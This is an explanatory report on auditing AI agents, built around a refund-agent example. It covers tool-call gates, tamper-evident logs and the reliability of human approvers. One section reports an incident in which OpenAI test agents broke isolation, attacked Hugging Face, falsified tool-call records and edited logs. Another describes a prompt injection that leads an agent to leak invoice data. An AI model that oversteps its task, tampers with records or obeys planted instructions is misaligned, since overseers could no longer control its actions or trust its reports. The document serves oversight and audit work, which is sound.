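*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of such a gate. Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls, extracts all the text in them and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands that would delete a database. It then checks the calls against the organisation's policies. It blocks calls that break a policy, holds other high-risk calls for a person to review and allows the rest. It also signs its records so that later changes can be detected.

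Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test set that the researchers assembled by hand, and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A customer waiting seconds for a language model would not notice this. The short delay is the most useful of the three results for the retailer, because it removes a common excuse for checking payments only afterwards.

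The 48 blocked attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if they were a random sample of all attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. But the researchers took them from documented techniques, which a gate built to recognise known patterns should handle well. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Two of them also worked on the paper by Nian and colleagues, who rely on these results and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

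A developer can also tune a gate to the test used to evaluate it. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a similar system that applies 170 rules and sends ambiguous calls to a model judge. The rules alone gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios written by the system's developers. Four optional rules, added for compatibility with the benchmark, raised this to 97.0%. The developers report both figures, but a buyer who saw only the higher one could not tell how much of that accuracy would carry over to real work.

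For the retailer, the biggest gap is that none of the attacks in the Aegis test involve refund policy. A request to pay $520 without approval contains no suspicious text, so an attack scanner would probably let it through. Aegis could enforce the $200 rule if the retailer added it as a policy, but the published results wouldn't show whether the retailer had written it correctly. The retailer can check this with a few dozen test payments, for example of $200 and $200.01, with and without approval.

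The false positive rate depends just as much on the test. At 1.2%, Aegis would wrongly stop 480 of the agent's 40,000 refunds each month. But all six false alarms in the test came from one kind of database query, which the refund agent might send constantly or never. The retailer could measure its own rate by running the gate for a week in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them.

### Where code runs out

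Suppose the retailer also requires the customer's account of what happened to justify the refund. A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base and attaches a photo. Code can confirm that she bought the lamp, that the courier delivered it and that the message has an attachment, but it cannot determine whether the photo shows a crack or whether her story explains the damage. Nian and colleagues likewise limit their framework to structural rules and leave open how to check compliance with a rule such as one against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

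The retailer can enforce part of this judgement rule in code. It can require the agent to select one of the four written grounds for a refund before paying. If the agent selects "the parcel never arrived", the code can hold the payment if the courier's records show a delivery scan. For a faulty item, the code can only check that the agent filled in the field, not that the claim is true. A complete record of faulty-item refunds is therefore no evidence that the agent's decisions were sound.

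A model judge could read all 38,000 smaller refunds a month, which no employee approves, and compare each complaint with the ground the agent selected for the refund. If it wrongly stopped 2% of them, employees would have 760 extra cases to review each month, or about 51 hours of work at four minutes each. That may be worthwhile, since the smaller refunds total about $1.5 million a month. The retailer should let the judge hold a payment that the code allows, but never release one that the code blocks. Then even a customer who persuaded both the agent and the judge could not get a large refund without an employee's approval.

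The written instructions are still useful. An agent that knows the $200 rule can tell the customer at the start that a colleague must approve the refund, and it will make fewer requests that the software has to block. The auditor should count the code, not the instructions, as the control.

### Least privilege and refusing by default

The retailer needs fewer rules if the agent can do less. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and request payments. It doesn't need to change the approval database, edit customers' bank details or create user accounts, so its login should not permit these actions. This restriction doesn't depend on judging individual cases correctly, and an auditor can verify it by reading the agent's list of permissions.

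It helps to decide separately whether an agent gets a tool and whether it may make a particular call with that tool, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) does. A tool's description is a poor basis for the first decision because it may omit side effects. A tool described as "look up order" might also be able to cancel the order. ToolGuardian therefore examines how a tool behaves when it runs and, where possible, its source code.

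Permissions can also depend on how far the agent is through its task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) represents a task as a graph of steps and lists the tools that each step allows. Plain code blocks any tool call that is outside the plan or too early. For instance, the refund agent could use the payment tool only after opening the order and recording the ground for the refund. This works better for refunds, which follow much the same steps each time, than for open-ended work such as research.

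The agent must also be unable to override or bypass the check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a system whose policy engine runs as a separate process, so a compromised agent cannot override it. Aegis governs only the calls that pass through it. The retailer is therefore safest putting the $200 rule in the payment system, where it applies to every agent and employee who requests a refund, including the finance team's unlisted agent.

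Finally, the retailer has to decide what happens when a check cannot run. The pseudocode initially sets the decision to "block", so large refunds stop if the approval system fails. *ElephantBroker* (2026) similarly rejects a call that lacks a required approval, and sends the agent a message explaining why. The explanation is important because an agent that receives only an error may try the call again in another form.

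Refusing by default does little harm when the agent handles refunds. If the approval system failed for three hours on a working day, about 36 large refunds would be delayed. If the software let them through instead, the retailer would pay out roughly $12,600 without approval and recover little of it. Refusing can do more harm with other agents. If an agent freezes stolen payment cards, blocking its request lets the thief keep spending, so the designer should ask which outcome is easier to undo.

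Managers will feel pressure to switch the check off during a long outage, especially when customers complain. The retailer should decide in advance who may switch it off, for how long and up to what refund amount, and the software should record each use of this permission as an exception. An auditor can test the default by disconnecting the approval system in the test copy and requesting a $300 refund. If the payment goes through, the agent can make payments that need approval while the approval system is down.

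## Keeping records an auditor can rely on

The code that enforces the $200 rule writes a record to a log each time it allows, holds or blocks a refund. An auditor reading the log in April must check whether it contains enough to tell if each rule was followed, whether it includes every refund, and whether anyone has changed it since March. Each check needs its own test, because a log can pass two and still fail the third.

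### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. To defend that verdict, the auditor must establish what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether the action complied with the policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. For each of these five, they name one condition that the agent's records must meet and two ways to measure it. Records can fail any one condition while meeting the other four, as the last column shows for the refund agent.

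| Condition | Measures | Case in which only this condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability: what happened? | Share of relevant actions on record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action | The log shows that the agent queried the order database, but not what the query returned |
| Lifecycle coverage: in what context? | Share of a run's phases on record; amount of activity in the missing phases | The log shows a payment of $150, but not the blocked attempt at $450 that came before it |
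| Policy checkability: can the auditor decide the rule? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it | A rule allows refunds only within 60 days of delivery, and the log has every action but no delivery dates |
| Responsibility attribution: who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain recovered | Another agent asked for the refund, and the log names only the refund agent |
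| Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify it | The log is complete, but the customer-service team can edit it without leaving a trace |

The measures come in pairs because a single number can hide a serious gap. A log that lists all 40,000 refunds but keeps only two of the eight fields needed to reconstruct each one scores 100% on the share of actions recorded and 25% on the share of fields. Two logs may each cover nine of a run's ten phases, while one lacks a single step and the other lacks 1,000. The share of decidable rules can mislead too, because it counts every rule equally. A retailer with 20 rules could report 95% when its one undecidable rule is about refunds above $200.

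The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, because a complete log is of little use if someone may have rewritten it. Nian and colleagues propose that the organisation set a minimum for each measure that determines whether an audit is possible, and they define a run of the agent as auditable if it meets every minimum. They do not say how high the minimums should be, and they have not yet measured all five conditions in a complete audit of a single deployed system.

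Their evidence that agents commonly fall short is indirect. They scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects with their own tool, which reported 617 security weaknesses. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They reason that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but some of the 617 may be false positives. In their scan of OpenClaw, a later version of the tool reported 680 findings, then automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

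### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The same paper contains a short proposition about rules that software can check. Each rule requires certain fields. If one of those fields is missing from every entry relevant to the rule, the verdict is "undecidable", however many events the log contains. This follows from the definition, which says a rule can be decided only if the relevant entries together supply all the required fields.

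To check the rule about large refunds, the auditor needs seven fields: the order, amount and time of the payment, and the employee's name, order, approved amount and time for the approval. Suppose the retailer's log has all of these except the approved amount, and records "approved: yes" instead. The auditor sees a payment of $520 with an earlier approval from a named employee. The employee may have approved $520, or she may have approved $220 before the agent paid $520. Both are consistent with the log, so the auditor can neither pass nor fail the payment.

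The same is true of all 2,000 large refunds, and the auditor still could not decide any of them if the log also held every conversation, the model's version and 50 other fields. In the earlier example from March, only three refunds were undecidable because the log had a field for the approval time and it was left blank in those three cases, whereas here the log has no field for the approved amount.

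A required field can be in any entry, so the auditor should check other records before reporting this result. If the approval system keeps the amount in its own database, the auditor can tell whether the rule was followed, provided that both systems use the same reference number for the refund. The proposition is also stricter than common sense, because if the log said "approved: no" beside a $300 payment, an auditor could report a deviation without knowing any approved amount. A missing field mainly prevents the retailer from showing that it complied.

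Adding the field in April won't fill in the amounts missing from March, and no employee will remember 2,000 of them. The retailer should therefore test the log before the agent goes live by listing the fields each criterion requires and checking for them in a few sample entries. This would take an afternoon for 20 rules.

### A minimal record for the refund agent

A workable design is to write one entry for each event and give all entries in the same case a shared number. An event is anything that changes the state of a refund, such as a request, a block, an approval or a payment.

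| Field | Example | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 118204 | Notice a gap in the sequence |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:03:07 | Check that approval came before payment |
| Case and order | Case 88120, order 5501 | Find earlier attempts and split refunds |
| Event | Requested, held, approved, refused, blocked, paid or failed | Reconstruct the order of events |
| Amount | $300, in the approval entry and again in the payment entry | Compare what the employee approved with what the agent paid |
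| Who acted, and at whose request | Refund agent, for a customer; or J. Ortiz, from the approval queue | Follow responsibility back to its source |
| Ground and supporting facts | "Never arrived"; the courier's record as it stood at 14:02 | Judge the decision on what was known at the time |
| Outcome and rule version | Held under version 7 of the rule | Apply the limit that was in force |
| Configuration | The release baseline in use | Separate refunds made before and after a change |
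| Payment reference | The payment processor's own number | Match the log to the money |
| Protection | The code of the previous entry, and a signature | Detect later changes |

The supporting facts are the easiest to leave out of a log. Solozobov points out that many logs keep enough to replay a decision by running the same software on the same inputs, but too little to judge whether the decision process was appropriate. In his example, a fraud system scores a transaction at 0.72 and lets it pass because only scores of 0.75 or more go to review. If the transaction turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs the score, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. With a language model, a replay may produce a different answer, so the log has to keep what the agent saw and did.

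Solozobov also proposes three levels of detail, from a light record of required fields to a full record with all the context. The retailer could keep full records for the 2,000 large refunds and a random 1% of the smaller ones, which adds 380 full records a month. It could keep light records for the rest. Software must choose the sample at random when each refund is requested, because nobody can add the missing context later. The light records still need every field that the structural rules require.

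The retailer may have to build the configuration field itself. Quessadda-Vial compared five commonly used platforms for monitoring software built on language models, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five could trace the steps of a run, but none had a built-in way to save the whole configuration as an unchangeable baseline. Her criteria may have been strict because she made the comparison to support her own scheme for managing configurations, so the retailer should check what its platform offers now.

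### Checking the log against the payments

To calculate the share of refunds that were logged, the auditor divides the number of refunds in the log by the number that took place. The second number has to come from outside the log. For refunds, the auditor can get it from the payment processor, which keeps its own list of every payment it made from the agent's account.

Suppose the processor's list for March has 40,000 payments and the agent's log has 39,700. The log covers 99.25% of the payments but leaves 300 unexplained. Those 300 come to about $17,000 if they are typical, but if they are all large refunds, they come to about $105,000 and make up 15% of the refunds that needed approval. The processor's list includes the amounts, so the auditor can check within minutes.

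The auditor should match logged refunds to payments one by one, using the processor's reference number, because comparing totals can hide mismatches. If 200 of the 39,700 logged refunds have no matching payment, perhaps because the processor rejected them, only 39,500 match and the number of unexplained payments rises from 300 to 500. The auditor should then sort the unmatched entries by cause. If every logged refund does match, 170 of the 300 remaining payments might be from the last minutes of 31 March, which the log dates to 1 April. Employees might have made another 100 by hand through the agent's account, which is itself a finding. The auditor would then examine each of the 30 that nobody can explain. The list of payments should come directly from the processor, since the team that runs the agent could otherwise filter it first.

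The processor has no record of refunds that the software blocked, or of approvals and vouchers. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest markers at the start and end of each phase, though they regard the problem as unsolved. An entry for "policy check started" without a matching result would then expose a gap. The markers don't help if the logging software was switched off and wrote neither entry. The retailer could also have the software record an hourly count of blocked refunds, even when it is zero, so that a missing count is noticeable. It could also attempt ten forbidden refunds in the test copy and check whether ten blocks appear in its log.

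### What append-only, hash-chained and signed logs prove

Complete records can still change before an audit. Nian and colleagues use a scale of evidence integrity that starts at level 0, where anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed. Level 1 is an append-only log, level 2 a hash-chained log and level 3 a signed log.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character changes the code, and nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same code. In a hash-chained log, the software computes each entry's code from that entry's content and the previous entry's code. The three entries below use invented codes, shortened to four characters.

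| Entry | Content | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02: J. Ortiz approves $250 for order 5501 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14:03: the agent pays $300 for order 5501 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 14:09: the agent pays $85 for order 5502 | 7be2 | 19f6 |

The agent broke the rule by paying $50 more than Ortiz approved, so the payment check is faulty. Suppose a manager wants to hide this by changing $250 to $300 in the first entry.

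An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let users delete or reorder old ones, so the manager cannot remove the approval if he has only ordinary access. Whoever administers the storage can get around this protection, and may leave no trace of the change in the entries.

With the hash chain, the altered first entry produces a new code, say d830, while the second entry still contains a41c. Anyone who recomputes the codes will see the mismatch. But a manager who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all three codes so that they are consistent. He could do the same for three million entries in seconds. To catch him, somebody outside his control must hold an earlier copy of the last code, 19f6.

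A digital signature makes this kind of rewriting harder. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key without trusting the retailer's systems. The manager can't produce valid signatures for his altered entries without the secret key, so it should not be on a machine that he or the agent controls.

Neither the chain nor the signatures reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log. If the manager deletes entry 3, the first two still verify, so the outside copy should include the number of entries. Signing a log late also has limited value. If the retailer signs March's log on 1 April, an auditor can't use the signature to detect changes that anyone made in March.

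None of the three methods can detect an event that the software never logged. If the agent paid a fourth refund at 14:15 through a route that bypassed the logging software, the three existing entries would still pass every test. The methods also don't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software recorded $85 for a payment of $850, the chain and the signature would protect the wrong amount. The auditor needs the processor's list to find either fault. Aegis both chains and signs its records with little delay, so speed is a weak reason to leave signatures out.

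### Reconstructing an incident at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 tested many of these ideas on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to establish what the agents had done and why. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

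They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning.

Having two sets of records let the investigators check one against the other, as the retailer can match payments to its log. During their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. An investigator who relied on the transcripts alone would have missed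 most of what happened, and nothing in them would have shown that.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely agent. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. For a sample of 100, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

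With these records they could establish how many agents took part, follow assignments from one agent to another, and conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring of their tasks worked. Several other matters stayed uncertain:

- The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. This was good enough for a history of the attack. It would not be good enough to decide whether an approval came a few seconds before a payment.
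- Parts of many transcripts were missing. Some activity disappeared when the agents' working environments reset, and some transcripts appeared to end early.
- At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one command although another had run. The cases that the investigators found were small and obvious tests by the agents. They could not rule out subtler ones, and their first search for deception had missed the falsification altogether.
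- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not exclude it.

The agents also had trouble trusting one another's messages, because any of them could post under any name. After one agent impersonated another by accident, some began to sign their messages. At least 19 posted public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. One agent seems to have acted on an apparently signed message without verifying the signature. A retailer that signs its log but never verifies the signatures would similarly be relying on entries it hadn't authenticated.

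### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the refund agent writes "the limit is $200, so I will split this into two payments", an auditor has evidence of why the agent split the refund, which the payment records would not show. The value of this evidence depends on faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects the considerations that actually led to the action.

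The transcripts from OpenAI contain a lot of candid reasoning. Agents repeatedly wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. But the investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that planned to manipulate their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it.

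METR is unsure why the agents treated the two so differently. One explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, so the agents may have learned to write it without regard to who reads it. If that is right, a developer who penalises a model for incriminating reasoning could remove that reasoning without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask the model's supplier whether it trains on the reasoning.

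In the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, the assistants also mentioned the regulation in nearly all their violations. This doesn't prove that their explanations were faithful, because an assistant can mention a rule and give a reason for breaking it that had no influence on its choice.

A retailer can test for this by changing one detail in a complaint and comparing the agent's decisions and reasoning. Suppose it gives the agent 200 pairs of complaints that are identical except that one version says the customer is a journalist. The agent pays 30 more of the journalists' claims, but its reasoning mentions the customer's job in only six of those 30. In the other 24, or 80%, the reasoning leaves out the detail that probably changed the result. Because a model's answers can also vary by chance, the retailer should run each version several times.

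Reasoning is also slow to read and easy to misread. Most of the transcripts from the incident were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. One classification, which the investigators did not have time to inspect in detail, found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour showed interest in the scoring system. The investigators also found that the analysis model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. An auditor who uses a model this way should read the original passages behind every serious finding.

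The retailer's auditor can reasonably treat an admission as a lead. For example, a passage about splitting payments is a good reason to check that customer's other refunds. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence. An agent writing "this refund complies with policy" doesn't show that it does, so the auditor should use the amounts, names and times to check compliance with the $200 rule.

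### When records are missing

Even a careful retailer will sometimes lose records or depend on a supplier that never kept them. Nian and colleagues point out that people also copy agents' output into emails, reports and ticketing systems, and copying it this way may remove the details of who produced it.

They report a method that recovers some of this information from the text alone. While each agent writes, the software slightly adjusts the agent's word choices according to a secret key. An auditor with access to the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text fragments to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, its accuracy in identifying agents was only about 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method's accuracy in that test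 is far too low to blame a particular agent in a particular case. The method also comes from the same research group, and no one has tested it against an attacker who tries to remove the signal.

Knowing which agent wrote the message to a customer wouldn't help much with auditing a refund, because it doesn't reveal whether an employee had approved the payment. If the refund log for one week in March disappeared, the auditor would do better to collect the processor's list, the approval system's database and the confirmation emails that customers received. Together these might establish the amounts, times and approvers, but they wouldn't show the attempts that the software blocked unless another system had also recorded them. Without such a record, the auditor should report the rules that depend on those attempts as undecidable for that week.

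### Who should hold the log, and for how long

The agent should not be able to write to its own log. In the OpenAI incident, agents often edited logs they could reach from their working environment. These edits did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a different mechanism produced them. In the falsified tool calls, however, the agents had interfered with the component that ran their commands, so the transcript recorded a false result. The safest place to record a refund is therefore the payment system, because it moves the money and the agent can do nothing there except request a payment.

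People who answer for the agent's performance also have a reason to make its record look better. The head of customer service should be able to read the log but not change it, while another department, such as finance or security, controls the storage and the signing key. The retailer can also send the log's latest code and entry count to its insurer or auditor every evening. This takes one short message, reveals nothing about customers, and keeps even the company as a whole from changing an earlier day's entries undetected. The terms of the audit should give the auditor the right to see the log itself.

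When an outside supplier is involved, the records are split between companies. If the courier's agent reports a parcel lost and the retailer's refund agent pays, neither company holds the complete record. Nian and colleagues list how several parties can reach a joint verdict in this situation as an open problem. The retailer can at least log the courier's reply and the time it arrived, and require the courier by contract to keep the matching record for the same period.

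The retailer should base how long it keeps the log on the date when somebody will last need it. Suppose it deletes records after six months, and an auditor starts work on 1 March 2027 on the year 2026. The records for January to August, two-thirds of the year, will already be gone. If the audit ends on 31 March, the retailer needs to keep January's records for 15 months, and longer if customers or insurers may still dispute a refund after that.

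Long retention conflicts with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and a full record of a complaint can include a home address, photographs and details of an illness. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest redaction, restricted access and selective recording, but they do not establish which of these leaves a record good enough for an audit.

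For the refund agent, the retailer can store the two kinds of information separately. Amounts, times, approvers and rule versions stay in the protected log for the full 15 months. The conversation and photographs go into a case file that is kept for less time, and the log contains only the file's hash. If the retailer later deletes the file, the chain stays intact, and the auditor can still check whether someone approved the refund in time. While the file exists, the auditor can also use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it. Somebody could work out a short piece of data, such as an email address, from its hash by hashing millions of likely addresses, so the software should add a random value before hashing and delete that value along with the file.

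Nobody can judge whether the employee decided well once the case file is deleted, so the retailer should keep the files for the 400 decisions in each quarter's review sample until the auditor has finished with them. It can delete most of the others earlier. The protected log still counts as personal data while an order number in it can be traced to a customer, so the retailer should also set a date for deleting the log.

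## Making human approval a real check

The retailer's log shows that J. Ortiz approved a refund before the agent paid it, but not whether she looked at the order. If she approves whatever the agent sends, the $200 rule only delays bad refunds.

### How approval becomes nominal

When approvers stop checking, the cause is usually their working conditions, most visibly the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The reports show how people respond to too many requests, but not how often careful users prevent damage.

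Approvers may also get too little information. In 31 of the reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request gives even an attentive user a reason to refuse. Similarly, a $210 refund can look fine until the approver learns that the customer has had three others this month.

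Lack of time has the same effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If Ortiz has 40 hours a month for her 2,000 requests instead of the 133 she needs, she can give each one 72 seconds. Reviewers also need expertise. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge the code. Similarly, an employee who can't interpret the courier's tracking codes would struggle to judge a claim that a parcel never arrived.

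Finally, approving may have no consequences for the approver. If Ortiz refuses a refund, the customer complains and she has to explain herself, but if she approves a bad one, probably nobody will find out. A refusal may also create more work, because agents often look for another way to finish the task after someone denies a request.

### Automation bias and Green's objection

An approver with enough time and information may still defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as Ortiz would if she missed a duplicate claim because the agent hadn't flagged it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it, as Ortiz would if she approved a "lost parcel" refund with a delivery scan in front of her. Giving her fewer cases should help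 with approval fatigue, which builds up as requests accumulate, but automation bias can affect even the first case of the day.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. Automation bias persisted in studies even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. People who overrule algorithms often do so wrongly. US judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention.

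Green's larger objection is that oversight policies can make flawed systems acceptable. Officials who would otherwise have to fix or abandon an unreliable algorithm can point to the person who checks it, and that person then takes the blame when it fails. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The retailer's managers could likewise launch an agent they know accepts weak claims, tell the insurer that an employee approves every large refund, and discipline her when she approves a bad one, even though they gave her 95 cases a day.

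Most of Green's evidence concerns people who use algorithmic predictions that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas Ortiz can look up whether the courier delivered the parcel. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff corrected many of the tool's errors, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. His argument doesn't show that refund approval must fail, but it puts the burden of proof on the retailer. The retailer should therefore measure whether its approvers catch bad refunds before it relies on them to make the agent safe.

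### People and a classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask users to approve each risky command, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic presented this figure in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to justify a change to the product. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier, which is a kind of model judge, makes the decision instead of the user.

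Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

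The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved. It wrongly allowed 116 others, and people refused six of those, so a person reviewing everything it allowed would have stopped about 5% of its misses. For this kind of command and reviewer, adding a human check after the automated one would have achieved very little.

People probably review commands better than they did in the experiment, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. The test also did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reports that serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, but it drew these sessions from a pool that its safety systems had already flagged. It also did not assign users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed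 in other ways.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment, and related studies give mixed results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They had a much easier job than Anthropic's testers because the requests were in plain language, the session took minutes, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, since 88% allowed the assistant to make an unrequested call to the airport. Still, the result shows that human reviewers are not always limited to a 13.6%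 catch rate.

The classifier's 89% isn't fixed either. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs when only some of them belonged to the user. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because it didn't examine edits to files inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the command to cancel a job, it sometimes edited the list of jobs directly. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, because they designed the tasks to be hard.

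Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The post warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

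The comparison mainly shows the retailer what happens when people approve a long series of mostly harmless requests. Ortiz's queue is such a series, so the retailer shouldn't assume that she does much better than Anthropic's testers. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 monthly requests (1%) should be refused. At a 13.6% catch rate, she would miss about 17 of them, worth roughly $6,000 at the average large refund of $350. At an 89% rate, she would miss about two, worth less than $800. These rates are only illustrative because they come from dangerous programming commands, and nobody has measured them for refunds.

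### Why override rate and response time are not enough

IMDA recommends that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight still works, and suggests two indicators. The override rate is how often reviewers reject or modify what the agent proposes, and a low rate may signal rubber-stamping. The response time is how long reviewers take to decide, and a short time may signal fatigue or automation bias. Both are easy to calculate from the approval log, but IMDA presents them as signals of a problem rather than proof of one.

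The override rate depends on how many requests deserve refusal. With 20 bad requests among 2,000, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, while someone who never looks approves 100%. A manager who sees the 99% could easily conclude that the perfect reviewer isn't reading the requests. If the retailer improves the agent so that only five requests a month are bad, her override rate falls to 0.25% and she looks even less careful. The same applies to Claude Code's 97% approval rate. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably routine, so we can't tell from the rate alone how many users were approving without reading.

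Setting a minimum override rate would make matters worse. If the retailer required Ortiz to refuse at least 3% of requests, she would have to refuse 60 a month, and at least 40 of those refunds would be valid. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign that human oversight is meaningful, and Green warns about this kind of reasoning.

Response time is most useful as evidence when it is very short. If Ortiz approves requests in five seconds each, she can't have opened the orders. A long response is much weaker evidence, since she may have left the request on her screen while answering email. Times also vary with the design of the screen, and slower decisions aren't always better. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Those who had to read a full chronological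 log took a median of 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5% of the bad requests. Those who saw the same facts assembled into a statement of the consequences took 33.2 seconds and approved 24.2%.

IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm. This can reveal one careless employee on a careful team, but if all but one reviewer approve without checking, it would single out the one who checks.

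### Testing approvers with known bad requests

Unlike these indicators, a seeded test can measure how many bad requests an approver catches. Somebody places known bad requests among the real ones and counts the refusals. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, lists a similar method, "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful.

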